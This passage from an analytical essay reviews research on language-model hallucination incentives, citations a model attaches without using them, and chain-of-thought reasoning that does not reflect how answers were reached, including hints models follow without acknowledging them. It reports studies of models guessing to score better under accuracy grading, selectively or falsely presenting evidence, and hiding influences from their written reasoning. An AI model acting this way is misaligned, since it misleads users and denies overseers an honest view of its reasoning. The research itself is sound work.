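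Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the prompt. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four models on the SimpleQA questions with and without a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The safeguard reduced every model's errors but also its accuracy, which fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the prompt stated a scoring rule equivalent to losing a point for each error,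 the safeguard raised all four models' scores. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored worse without the safeguard than if they had abstained on every question.

This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly notes that the 2025 paper names both ignorance and incentives as causes without separating them empirically. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is in AbstentionBench, where Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tulu 3 after each stage of its training. The model abstained less after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, as the incentive explanation predicts. But on questions with missing context, abstention had already dropped sharply at an earlier stage, when the model was learning from example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that those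 examples may have included few such questions. If so, the model may never have learned that it could decline to answer.

The incentive explanation also fits Bronder's experiment poorly. Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing scores higher than abstaining, but checking scores higher still. Either value was possible in each gap, so a guess could easily be wrong, whereas one tool call would have shown which was correct. A model good at maximising its accuracy would have made the call every time. Qwen may have picked up a habit of guessing from tests that offered no tools, but Bronder's results can't confirm that.

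Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, must always produce some continuation and has no internal representation of what it doesn't know. On this view, better incentives can change how a model phrases its answers but can't remove the cause of false answers. As evidence, they present a program outside the model that checks claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails the check.

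This argument isn't convincing, because "I don't know" is also a continuation, and so is a tool call, which Gemma produced 512 times out of 512. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) presents evidence that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable, even when they fail to abstain. The success of an outside check doesn't show that incentives can't work.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations, both compatible with the incentive one. One is a mathematical argument that no language model can be right about every input. The other is training on the preferences of human raters, who tend to like answers that agree with them. The mathematical argument implies that some errors will remain under any grading scheme, but not that a model has to answer when it could abstain.

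A more practical objection is that models may not follow a stated penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions. With the threshold *t* at 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The rate had little room to rise from 93%, but it didn't rise without the line either.

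The four larger models in the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, so the problem may be confined to weaker models. Moon's models also had not been trained under such a scoring rule. When Moon tried training one of them to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 0.3 but 31% at the stricter 0.5, where it should have answered fewer. A version trained on four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose. However, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 5% to 93%.

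## Sources that are cited but not used

A model can answer a question correctly and cite a page that supports the answer without having used the page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes a *correct* citation, whose source supports the statement, from a *faithful* one, whose source also had a causal influence on it.

Wallat and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for the capital of Germany and the model has two documents, one saying that the capital is Berlin and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. This citation is correct, and it is also faithful if the model took the answer from that document. But any large model learned this fact in training, so it could have answered from parametric knowledge and then picked a document that agreed,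 which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. A model that post-rationalises might even cite the nightlife document just because it contains the word "Berlin", and that citation would be incorrect as well as unfaithful.

Systems that write the answer first and then search for sources post-rationalise by design. Systems that read the documents before answering may also post-rationalise, but only an experiment on the model can show whether they do.

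### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Philosophers distinguish between having good reasons for a belief and holding the belief because of them. The basing relation is their term for the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* discusses a case from Keith Lehrer, in which a superstitious lawyer defends a man whom everyone believes guilty of eight murders. The lawyer comes to believe that the client is innocent of the eighth because the cards indicate it. He then finds a complicated argument that shows this, but the argument alone would never have convinced him. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because the lawyer's belief results solely from the cards.

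A model that remembers an answer and then attaches a page to it resembles this lawyer presenting the argument in court.

Accounts differ on what it takes for a belief to be based on a reason. On causal accounts, the reason must produce or sustain the belief in an appropriate way. On doxastic accounts, it is enough that the person considers the reason a good one. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) also describes a dispositional account, on which a belief is based on a reason roughly if the person would revise or give up the belief if they lost the reason.

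The causal and dispositional accounts apply fairly well to models, because researchers can remove or change a passage and see whether the answer changes without deciding whether the model has beliefs. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), a philosophical paper on models' explanations, similarly presents its tests as assessing functional properties, not as attributing mental states. The doxastic account is less useful. If attaching a citation counted as taking the page to be a good reason, every cited page would count as used, including those a model added as an afterthought.

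One difficulty with the causal account also applies to citations. Suppose someone is startled to see a friend, spills hot tea on her leg and then believes that her leg hurts. Seeing her friend helped to cause that belief, but it isn't her evidence for it. Similarly, a passage could prompt a model to recall an answer from memory instead of taking it from the passage. Wallat and colleagues' definition would count a citation to that passage as faithful if the passage supports the answer.

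### Moving a citation with a few words

If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text to the documents shouldn't change it as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then added a short phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different, unrelated document and asked the question again. The phrase alone is no evidence about which penguin is the largest, so the model had no good reason to cite that document.

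| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's abstract describes this result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The figure measures how often Command R+ cited a document after one kind of phrase was planted in it, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. Command R+ could also cite several documents for one statement, so in some of these cases it may have added the doctored document and kept the original citation. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they also assume the inserted phrase doesn't alter how the model arrives at its answer.

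### A controlled reproduction

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeats the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then appended the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still there.

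They also added a control that the original study lacked. A model might sometimes cite the doctored passage even without the planted words, so they subtracted that rate:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version of the test, they planted the words in a retrieved passage that the answer hadn't cited. The control rate here has to be zero, because taking the words out restores the original prompt and the model, run without randomness, would give its original answer again. When they instead swapped in a passage from an unrelated question, they had to measure the control rate. Without the planted words, the model cited that passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

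The control matters far more when the doctored passage is one that the answer already cites for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan selected the passages on that basis, so all the answers cited them even without planting. After planting, 79% to 90% of answers cited the passage somewhere, which would suggest widespread post-rationalisation if there were no control. When only a citation on the matching sentence counts, planting the words had an effect in 11% to 20% of cases.

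The table shows the attributable rates from the main version, in percent. The last three columns are for models that other researchers made by training the same Qwen model further.

| Source of the questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
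| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results for Qwen as roughly one citation in seven. Pooling the three sets gives 145 of 1,123 citations, or 12.9%, which is closer to one in eight.

The control can't explain why this is so much lower than 57%, because subtracting zero changes nothing. The two studies differ in other ways, and the effect of some of these can be estimated:

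- Wallat and colleagues counted only the cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer, which were 63% to 70% of the total. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. If none of the excluded answers cited the doctored document, including them would lower the 57% to between 36% and 40%.
- Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation only if it was attached to the matching sentence. This makes little difference, since counting citations anywhere in the answer raises their rate on NQ only from 14.0% to 17.8%.

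Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from the model and the prompt. Khan and Bhuyan told Qwen to put exactly one citation on each sentence, so it could cite the doctored passage only in place of the original. I expect this matters a lot, but neither study tested it.

Khan and Bhuyan also concede that a model that cites the doctored passage could just be following instructions. The prompt told it to answer using only the passages, and after planting, the doctored passage does contain the claim's words. They didn't check by hand how often this applies. This explanation doesn't fit the Ledger case, because the cartoon summary with four extra words still doesn't say who played the Joker in the film. But a planted phrase that contained a full name and date might be reasonable to cite.

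A larger problem is that the test shows how the model picks a citation, not where its answer came from. Qwen could have taken the answer from the article on Ledger and then chosen a citation by matching words. Conversely, a citation that did not change might accompany an answer drawn from the model's training data. The share of cited sources that went unused could therefore be higher or lower than one in seven.

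### Rewarding correct answers

The three further-trained models in the table are search agents, which learned to search, read and answer through reinforcement learning. During this training, an automatic check rewarded final answers that matched a reference answer. Khan and Bhuyan found no sign that this also makes citations more faithful. Search-R1 and ReSearch were sometimes slightly better than the original Qwen and sometimes slightly worse. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, so a smaller benefit could have gone undetected.

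This isn't surprising, because an agent that gives the right answer with the wrong citation still gets the full reward. The experiment was a somewhat unnatural test, though, because the agents had learned to run their own searches but here all received the same five passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the rates for the two models come from different sets of questions.

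### How a model decides to cite

A study of one model's internal signals gives some support to the idea that citing and answering are partly separate. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, with either a document that gave the answer or an unrelated one. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to write the opening bracket of a citation or to end the sentence.

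The signals at the word "Uganda", which appeared in both the document and the question, had a strong effect, while those at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. The researchers restored over 90% of missing citations by amplifying the parts of the model that favoured citing, with almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers. They infer that citing may depend on a shallow process, such as matching names, that runs in parallel with answering.

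The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. They also used random sentences about other subjects as their unrelated documents, so a matching name and real relevance nearly always occurred together. A document that mentioned Uganda without naming its capital would have been a better test of whether the name alone is enough.

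### Removing the evidence

A more direct way to find out whether a model needs its evidence is to take the evidence away, which researchers call evidence ablation. This is close to the dispositional account of basing turned into an experiment. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, use it to test fact-checking models, in a procedure they call Fact-Ablated Evaluation:

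1. The model receives a claim and a set of numbered sentences. It labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and cites the sentences behind its verdict.
2. A program deletes the cited sentences.
3. The model judges the same claim again, using the sentences that remain.
4. The program deletes whatever the model cited this time, and the cycle continues for four rounds of deletion.

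Suppose the claim is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, and only one sentence supports it. If that sentence is removed, the model should change its verdict to "not enough information". Llama models often kept the original verdict and cited another sentence that didn't support the claim.

The scores use the model's accuracy *a*ᵣ after *r* rounds, where *a*₀ is its accuracy before any deletion. The original label still counts as the correct one after the evidence has gone, so a *fall* in accuracy is the desired result. The retained share of accuracy is *g*ᵣ = *a*ᵣ/*a*₀, and with *R* as the number of rounds, the three scores are

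- Immediate sensitivity = 1 − *g*₁
- End-state retention = 1 − *g*_R
- Ideal offset = 1 − (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*_R)/*R*

All three are usually given as percentages, and higher is better. This makes "end-state retention" a confusing name, since a model that retains nothing scores 100. Ideal offset is flawed because it doesn't account for starting accuracy, so a model that got every claim wrong from the beginning would have a perfect score.

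GPT-4o-mini, for example, correctly judged 87.24% of the claims in FEVER, a large set of claims to check against Wikipedia. Its immediate sensitivity was 54.91, so it retained 1 − 0.5491 = 0.4509 of its accuracy after the first deletion. Multiplying this by 87.24% gives 39.3%, so it still gave its original, correct verdict on about 39% of the claims without the sentences it had cited. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table.

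| Model | Accuracy before deletion | After one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 96.2% | 85.8% | 85.6% |

The last row is the most striking. Standard fine-tuning, in which the model learns from claims paired with the right verdict and evidence, raised Llama's accuracy to 96.18%. But its immediate sensitivity was only 10.75, and further deletions made almost no difference. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose this model, even though its verdicts hardly depended on the evidence it cited. (REAL, a training method from the same paper that also includes examples with the evidence removed, raised the sensitivity to 99.06.)

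Deng and colleagues left out all claims whose correct label was "not enough information", so standard fine-tuning never included that label. The fine-tuned model may have learned that every claim is either supported or refuted. That would explain why it kept giving verdicts, but not why about 86% of them were right, which is presumably much better than guessing. The model must have been drawing on something, whether memory, leftover evidence or clues in the wording of the claims.

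The claim in the paper's abstract that off-the-shelf models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence provided is stronger than these results support. Three of the four models in the table lost more than half of their accuracy after a single deletion, and Gemini's accuracy fell to almost zero.

### Signs of memory inside the model

Deng and colleagues also looked for parametric knowledge in the model's internal activity. They had the model check claims both with evidence and without it, when it had only the claim and an instruction to use its general knowledge. For each condition, they selected the most active neurons that together made up 90% of the total activation. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%. The researchers interpret the neurons that were active only without evidence as a sign of parametric knowledge, which may compete with the evidence when the model has both.

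This is weak evidence for reliance on memory. The two prompts contained different instructions and different amounts of text, so some neurons would differ whatever the model was doing. The overlap also doesn't show which neurons determined the verdict.

A second analysis followed the model's hidden state, the set of numbers in its final layer just before it starts to write the verdict. The question was whether deleting evidence moves this state towards the one the model has when it works from memory. If *h*₀ is the state with all the evidence, *h*ᵣ the state after *r* deletions and *h*ₖ the state with only the claim, the measure is

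cos(*h*ᵣ − *h*₀, *h*ₖ − *h*₀)

which is 1 if the deletions move the state straight towards the memory-based one. In the ordinary Llama model it rose as the evidence disappeared, clearly on FEVER and Check-COVID (a set of claims about Covid-19), but only from 0.427 to 0.456 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. In the REAL-trained model it stayed flatter.

The drift is expected if the model falls back on memory. However, deleting evidence also makes the input more like a bare claim, so the state could move in that direction even in a model that was about to abstain. The comparison with the REAL-trained model helps a little, because its evidence was deleted in the same way. But that model had learned to give a different verdict in this situation, and the hidden state just before a verdict probably reflects the coming verdict. To show that memory produced the answers, researchers would have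 to interfere with the memory-related activity and see whether the verdicts changed.

### When a stable answer proves little

A model may have used a source even if its answer survives the source's removal, because other valid evidence may remain. GPT-4o-mini initially cited only 70% of the sentences that FEVER's annotators had marked as evidence, so about 30% remained after the first deletion. The annotators had also aimed to mark enough evidence to settle each claim rather than all of it. Some of the 39% may therefore come from claims that the remaining text still settled, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that redundant evidence could have this effect.

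Later rounds reduce the problem because the program also deletes any replacement evidence the model cites. After four rounds, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 19% on FEVER but about 2% or less on the other three datasets, two of which concern climate change and Covid-19. The model surely remembered a lot about both subjects, so if it had been answering from memory all along, it would presumably have kept answering correctly, unless the lack of text made it more cautious.

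Evidence ablation also gives the wrong result when a model has two sufficient grounds for a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the centre, which would stay up on the corner legs alone or on the centre leg alone. If someone has two good reasons for a belief and either would be enough to cause it, the belief is normally based on both. Removing one reason wouldn't change the belief, so a simple reading of the dispositional account wrongly implies that the belief isn't based on that reason. Kevin McCain's causal account avoids this by setting the redundant causes aside before testing each reason. With a model, that would mean switching off its memory of a fact, which is much harder than deleting a passage.

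Changing the source is an easier way to test whether a model used it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a date or number with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. The model relied on the passages if it gives the false value, and on memory if it repeats the original. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5 7B answered that Apple released it on "June 29, 1967". But when they gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire, the model answered 1037, the date it had learned in training, and still cited two of the passages.

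By this test, six small open models answered from memory between 1.2% and 15.7% of the time. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of these answers, about as often as they did to answers from the passages. An earlier version of the experiment gave rates of answering from memory roughly twice as high, because the researchers had forgotten to change the passages' titles, where the models could read the original date.

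The results also show that deletion tests can be badly misleading. Without any passages, Qwen2.5 7B could still produce the value in 220 of 425 answers. A deletion test would therefore suggest that the model hadn't used its sources for more than half of the answers. But when the passages contained a false value, the model followed them in 191 of those 220 cases and gave the value from memory in the other 29. In the 191 cases, the passages and the model's memory had each been enough to produce the original answer. Abbas and colleagues also tried ContextCite, a published method that deletes many random combinations of text to find which parts influenced an answer. It was no better than chance at identifying the answers that came from memory.

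Substitution has its own weakness, because a model may reject a false value as implausible. Moving the dates by 2 to 5 years gave a rate of 4.6% for Qwen2.5 7B, while moving them by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. A model that rejects a nineteenth-century date for the iPhone isn't making a mistake. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen often responded better by reporting the value in the passages and warning that it looked like an error. Even a plausible substitution can't show whether the model used the passages or its memory when the two agreed, since it only tests cases where they conflict.

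### Does an unused source harm the reader?

A reader who opens a cited page and finds that it fully supports the claim has a good reason to believe the claim, whether or not the model used the page. Scholars often remember a fact first and look up a reference afterwards. Similarly, if a superstitious lawyer believes his client is innocent because of a card reading but gives the jury a sound argument, jurors who follow the argument can reasonably acquit.

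A page can confirm a claim even if the model didn't get the claim from it. The hypothetical migraine trial, for example, is just as good a reason to believe its result if the model already knew the result. Abbas and colleagues go too far in arguing that such a page cannot confirm the claim. The page is weaker evidence, though, if the model picked it from several because it was the only one that agreed, since the reader never sees the ones that didn't.

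Readers who don't open the page are more exposed, because they may take a citation as a sign that the model's answer came from the source. Van Dort and Heuss point out that the people who depend most on these systems are often the least able to check. For these readers, an unused source is harmless only as long as it agrees with the model's memory. Suppose the researchers behind the migraine trial find a mistake and correct the daltrexine group's average from 11 migraine days to 12. A model that memorized the old figure might keep giving it while citing the corrected report, much as Qwen did with the Seljuk Empire. The citation was already unfaithful before the correction, and now it would also be incorrect.

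Checking whether citations are correct can't show that a model didn't use them, because an unused citation can still be correct. The automatic checkers that Abbas and colleagues tried couldn't tell answers the model remembered from other answers. The researchers attribute this to the model choosing citations that agree with its answer, but that explanation doesn't fit their experiment. They had removed the remembered value from every passage, so the cited passages gave a different value from the answer. The checkers still missed the mismatch, which a person would have noticed by comparing 1037 with 1866.

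## Reasoning whose stated grounds do not lead to its conclusion

A model's own writing can also be the evidence for its answer. Many current models work through a problem in words before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and readers will treat it as the grounds for the answer. It can fail as grounds in three ways, and the daltrexine trial can illustrate each.

| Fault | Written steps | Conclusion |
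|---|---|---|
| Faulty step | Four people taking daltrexine dropped out because of nausea. | Only four people taking daltrexine had nausea. |
| Contradiction | In the final month, the daltrexine group averaged 11 migraine days and the placebo group 13. Fewer is better. | The placebo group did better. |
| Unused reasoning | In the final month, the daltrexine group averaged 11 migraine days and the placebo group 13. Fewer is better. | The daltrexine group did better. (The user had said she hoped so, and the model would have agreed whatever the numbers were.) |

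The conclusion about nausea doesn't follow, because other people may have felt sick but stayed in the trial. A careful reader can catch a faulty step or a contradiction. Reasoning that a model states but doesn't use looks exactly like good reasoning, so finding it takes an experiment, as with sources that a model cites but doesn't use.

### Knowing the facts and still choosing wrongly

A model can go wrong because it lacks a fact or because it fails to apply one it has. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, try to tell these apart. They define "inference misalignment" as a mismatch between the answer the prompt supports and the answer the model's learned associations favour. This overlaps with faulty reasoning steps, but they score only final answers, so a model can fail their test without writing any steps.

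In one of their examples, a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to get there too. In their framework, a prompt contains *keys*, such as "50 metres" and "car wash", and each key calls up a *task*, such as choosing how to travel a short distance. The model's answer is a weighted mixture over all the pairs:

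P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(key, task | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, key, task)

Let *s* be the shortcut answer (walk) and *r* the right one (drive). Let π be how common the pair behind each answer is in the training text, and *c* how strongly that pair favours its answer. Hu and colleagues prove that, approximately,

P(*s*)/P(*r*) ≥ π(*s*)/π(*r*) × *c*(*s*)/*c*(*r*)

so a sufficiently common shortcut wins. The proof assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two keys. This comes close to assuming the result, since the puzzle is why the model ignores what the prompt tells it. Hu and colleagues accept that the assumption fits only keys that rarely appear together in training.

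TrapQA, a test by Hu and colleagues, has two parts. The larger has 2,925 questions. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. The model has to pick the right name without searching the web. Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding facts separately, with one question for each scientist.

| Model | Reasoning | Errors | Errors when it knew both facts | Share of errors made knowing both facts |
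|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.2% | 2.6% | 80.4% |

The last column makes Gemini look worst, but only because Gemini knew both facts for about 97% of the questions, so almost any error it made would count. The column before it is more informative. DeepSeek without reasoning picked the wrong scientist about a third of the time even when it could state both deciding facts. Reasoning reduced this kind of error sharply for DeepSeek and Claude, which suggests that writing out the steps helps a model apply what it knows. (Gemini also helped to write the questions,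 so its low error rate may not be comparable.)

When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The models could evidently draw the inference when given the facts, so their difficulty was recalling the deciding fact when a question required it.

The training-frequency explanation has less support. Hu and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data, so they used the scientists' fame on Wikipedia as a rough substitute. Every model made *fewer* errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. They conclude that the shortcuts must be narrower, such as a link between a person and an award, but they didn't measure those links either.

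The other part of TrapQA has 500 everyday questions like the one about the car wash. In one, maintenance staff need to read a mower's serial plate and try a key in its fuel cap, but a model advised the user to walk over without the mower. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. These cases are closer to a faulty reasoning step, because the prompt contains the information needed to answer correctly.

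### Right answers with the wrong reasoning

A faulty step or a contradiction can also accompany a correct answer. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by giving six Llama and Qwen models multiple-choice questions in six languages, mostly about history and politics. They translated the responses into English and cut off the final answers. Another model, Llama 4 Scout, then judged which option the remaining reasoning supported. The table gives the share of answers for which the judge chose a different option, from the best model to the worst.

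| Language | When the answer was right | When the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6–2.0% | 3.4–12.9% |
| Spanish | 0.7–2.4% | 8.1–17.1% |
| Ukrainian | 0.7–1.9% | 9.0–20.6% |
| Arabic | 0.9–2.1% | 13.3–21.8% |
| Hindi | 1.0–2.7% | 11.6–27.0% |
| Korean | 6.3–8.9% | 18.0–28.1% |

Ovalle and colleagues emphasise that reasoning was at least twice as inconsistent in non-Latin scripts as in Latin ones. Among correct answers, Korean accounts for nearly all of this gap. The average inconsistency rate across models was 1.5% for Arabic and 1.3% for Ukrainian, about the same as the 1.4% for English and Spanish. Bad translation could explain some of the Korean result, since the hand check they describe covered only 30 responses in Spanish.

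The judge is a bigger problem because it matched the human annotators on only 15 of 24 items and seems to have made a mistake in one of the paper's own examples. A Qwen model rejected option A and argued for option D, but the judge recorded the reasoning as supporting A. When the measured rate is below 3%, a few such mistakes could account for much of it. The judge's instructions were also to pick the most likely option even if the support was weak, so this method should catch contradictions much better than faulty steps.

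### A small error early on

Reasoning can also be consistent but fail because an early premise is false. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested this with about 13,000 claims, each worded in five ways. For example, the neutral version of one prompt is a question about whether the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile (it is west), and the most insistent version is a demand for a comprehensive report confirming that it is east. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, correctly disagreed with 79% of false claims when the wording was neutral but only 30% when the user demanded a report.

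Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims. To find out why, the researchers read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the written reasoning expressed uncertainty. In 82% of "these instances", the model introduced small errors while assembling supporting evidence, and later steps built on them until they reached a confident conclusion. It is unclear whether "these instances" means all 240 responses or only the uncertain ones. If it means only the uncertain ones, this pattern occurred in about 47% of the total.

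The models selected or misrepresented evidence in 43% of cases. They invented evidence in about 12%, almost always when the user had asked for an article or a report. Sathyanathan and colleagues describe the selective use of evidence as deceptive. That fits the definition of deception in *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers any output that systematically creates false beliefs, with or without intent. But a user who demands a report confirming a claim has asked for one-sided evidence, so in some of these cases the models were following instructions.

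### Writing a case for a forced verdict

Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, fixed the conclusion before the model wrote its reasoning. Most language models write from left to right, but a masked diffusion model starts with blanks and can fill them in any order, so a researcher can insert a verdict and let the model write the justification around it. Devasier gave one such model, LLaDA-8B, real-world claims with evidence, inserted the wrong verdict each time, and had another model classify the justifications.

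| What the justification did | Share |
|---|---|
| Contradicted the wrong verdict and supported the right one | 44% |
| Defended the wrong verdict with a logical error | 37% |
| Defended the wrong verdict with invented facts | 13% |
| Other | 6% |

The classifier could also label a justification as cherry-picking, but Devasier reports no separate figure for that label, so it was either rare or merged into another category.

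One claim was that Amy Coney Barrett joined the US Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The evidence confirmed her appointment but gave no date. When forced to call the claim false, LLaDA wrote that the date was wrong and invented another, saying she "was confirmed on September 26, 2020". Another claim was that the United Nations had *removed* Jammu and Kashmir from a list of unresolved disputes. When forced to call it true, the model argued that the dispute had never been on the agenda and wrongly inferred from this that it had been removed.

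Devasier treats the 44% as cases where the model kept its integrity, because the justification followed the evidence. A reader would still see a verdict that contradicts its explanation. Devasier had inserted the verdict beforehand, so none of the justifications produced it.

LLaDA also tends to settle on a verdict without being forced to, and did so in the first few steps even when prompted to give the justification first. When Devasier held back the verdict until 90% of the justification was in place, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%, because errors in the justification overturned verdicts that had started out right. So the justification can influence the verdict, but not always for the better. The experiment used a single small model and very short justifications, and its results may not generalise to models that write from left to right.

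### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

The reasoning a model writes before its answer may not be what led to that answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces how they have tested this. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted biasing features in prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models followed these cues but didn't mention them in their reasoning. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or added mistakes to it. If the answer stays the same after such changes, the model probably didn't depend on the reasoning. They found that how much models depended on it varied greatly from task to task. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning in more natural settings, without planted hints.

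In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with six kinds of planted hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young applied the same kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. However, the rates depend on the scoring method, as three classifiers applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

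In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they know. A simpler explanation is that answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

Hints can also reach a model through a tool, such as an email search. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt had a cue about the user's preferences, for example that the user was conservative. The researchers checked whether the answer matched the preference and whether the reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor the answer to it. All 15 models mentioned this decision less often when the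 cue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B.

Some of those answers may have matched the cue by coincidence. Each scenario appeared with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cue and took a side would match it about half the time. The actual match rate was between 43% and 58%, depending on the type of cue. Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model took a firm position without any cue, but this doesn't rule out coincidental matches. If cues from tools have less influence, more of the matches will be coincidences, and the reasoning will correctly omit the cue in those cases.

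Developers have no common standard for testing whether a model's chain of thought is faithful. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both report such evaluations but conduct them differently, and no leading developer reports a comprehensive set.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

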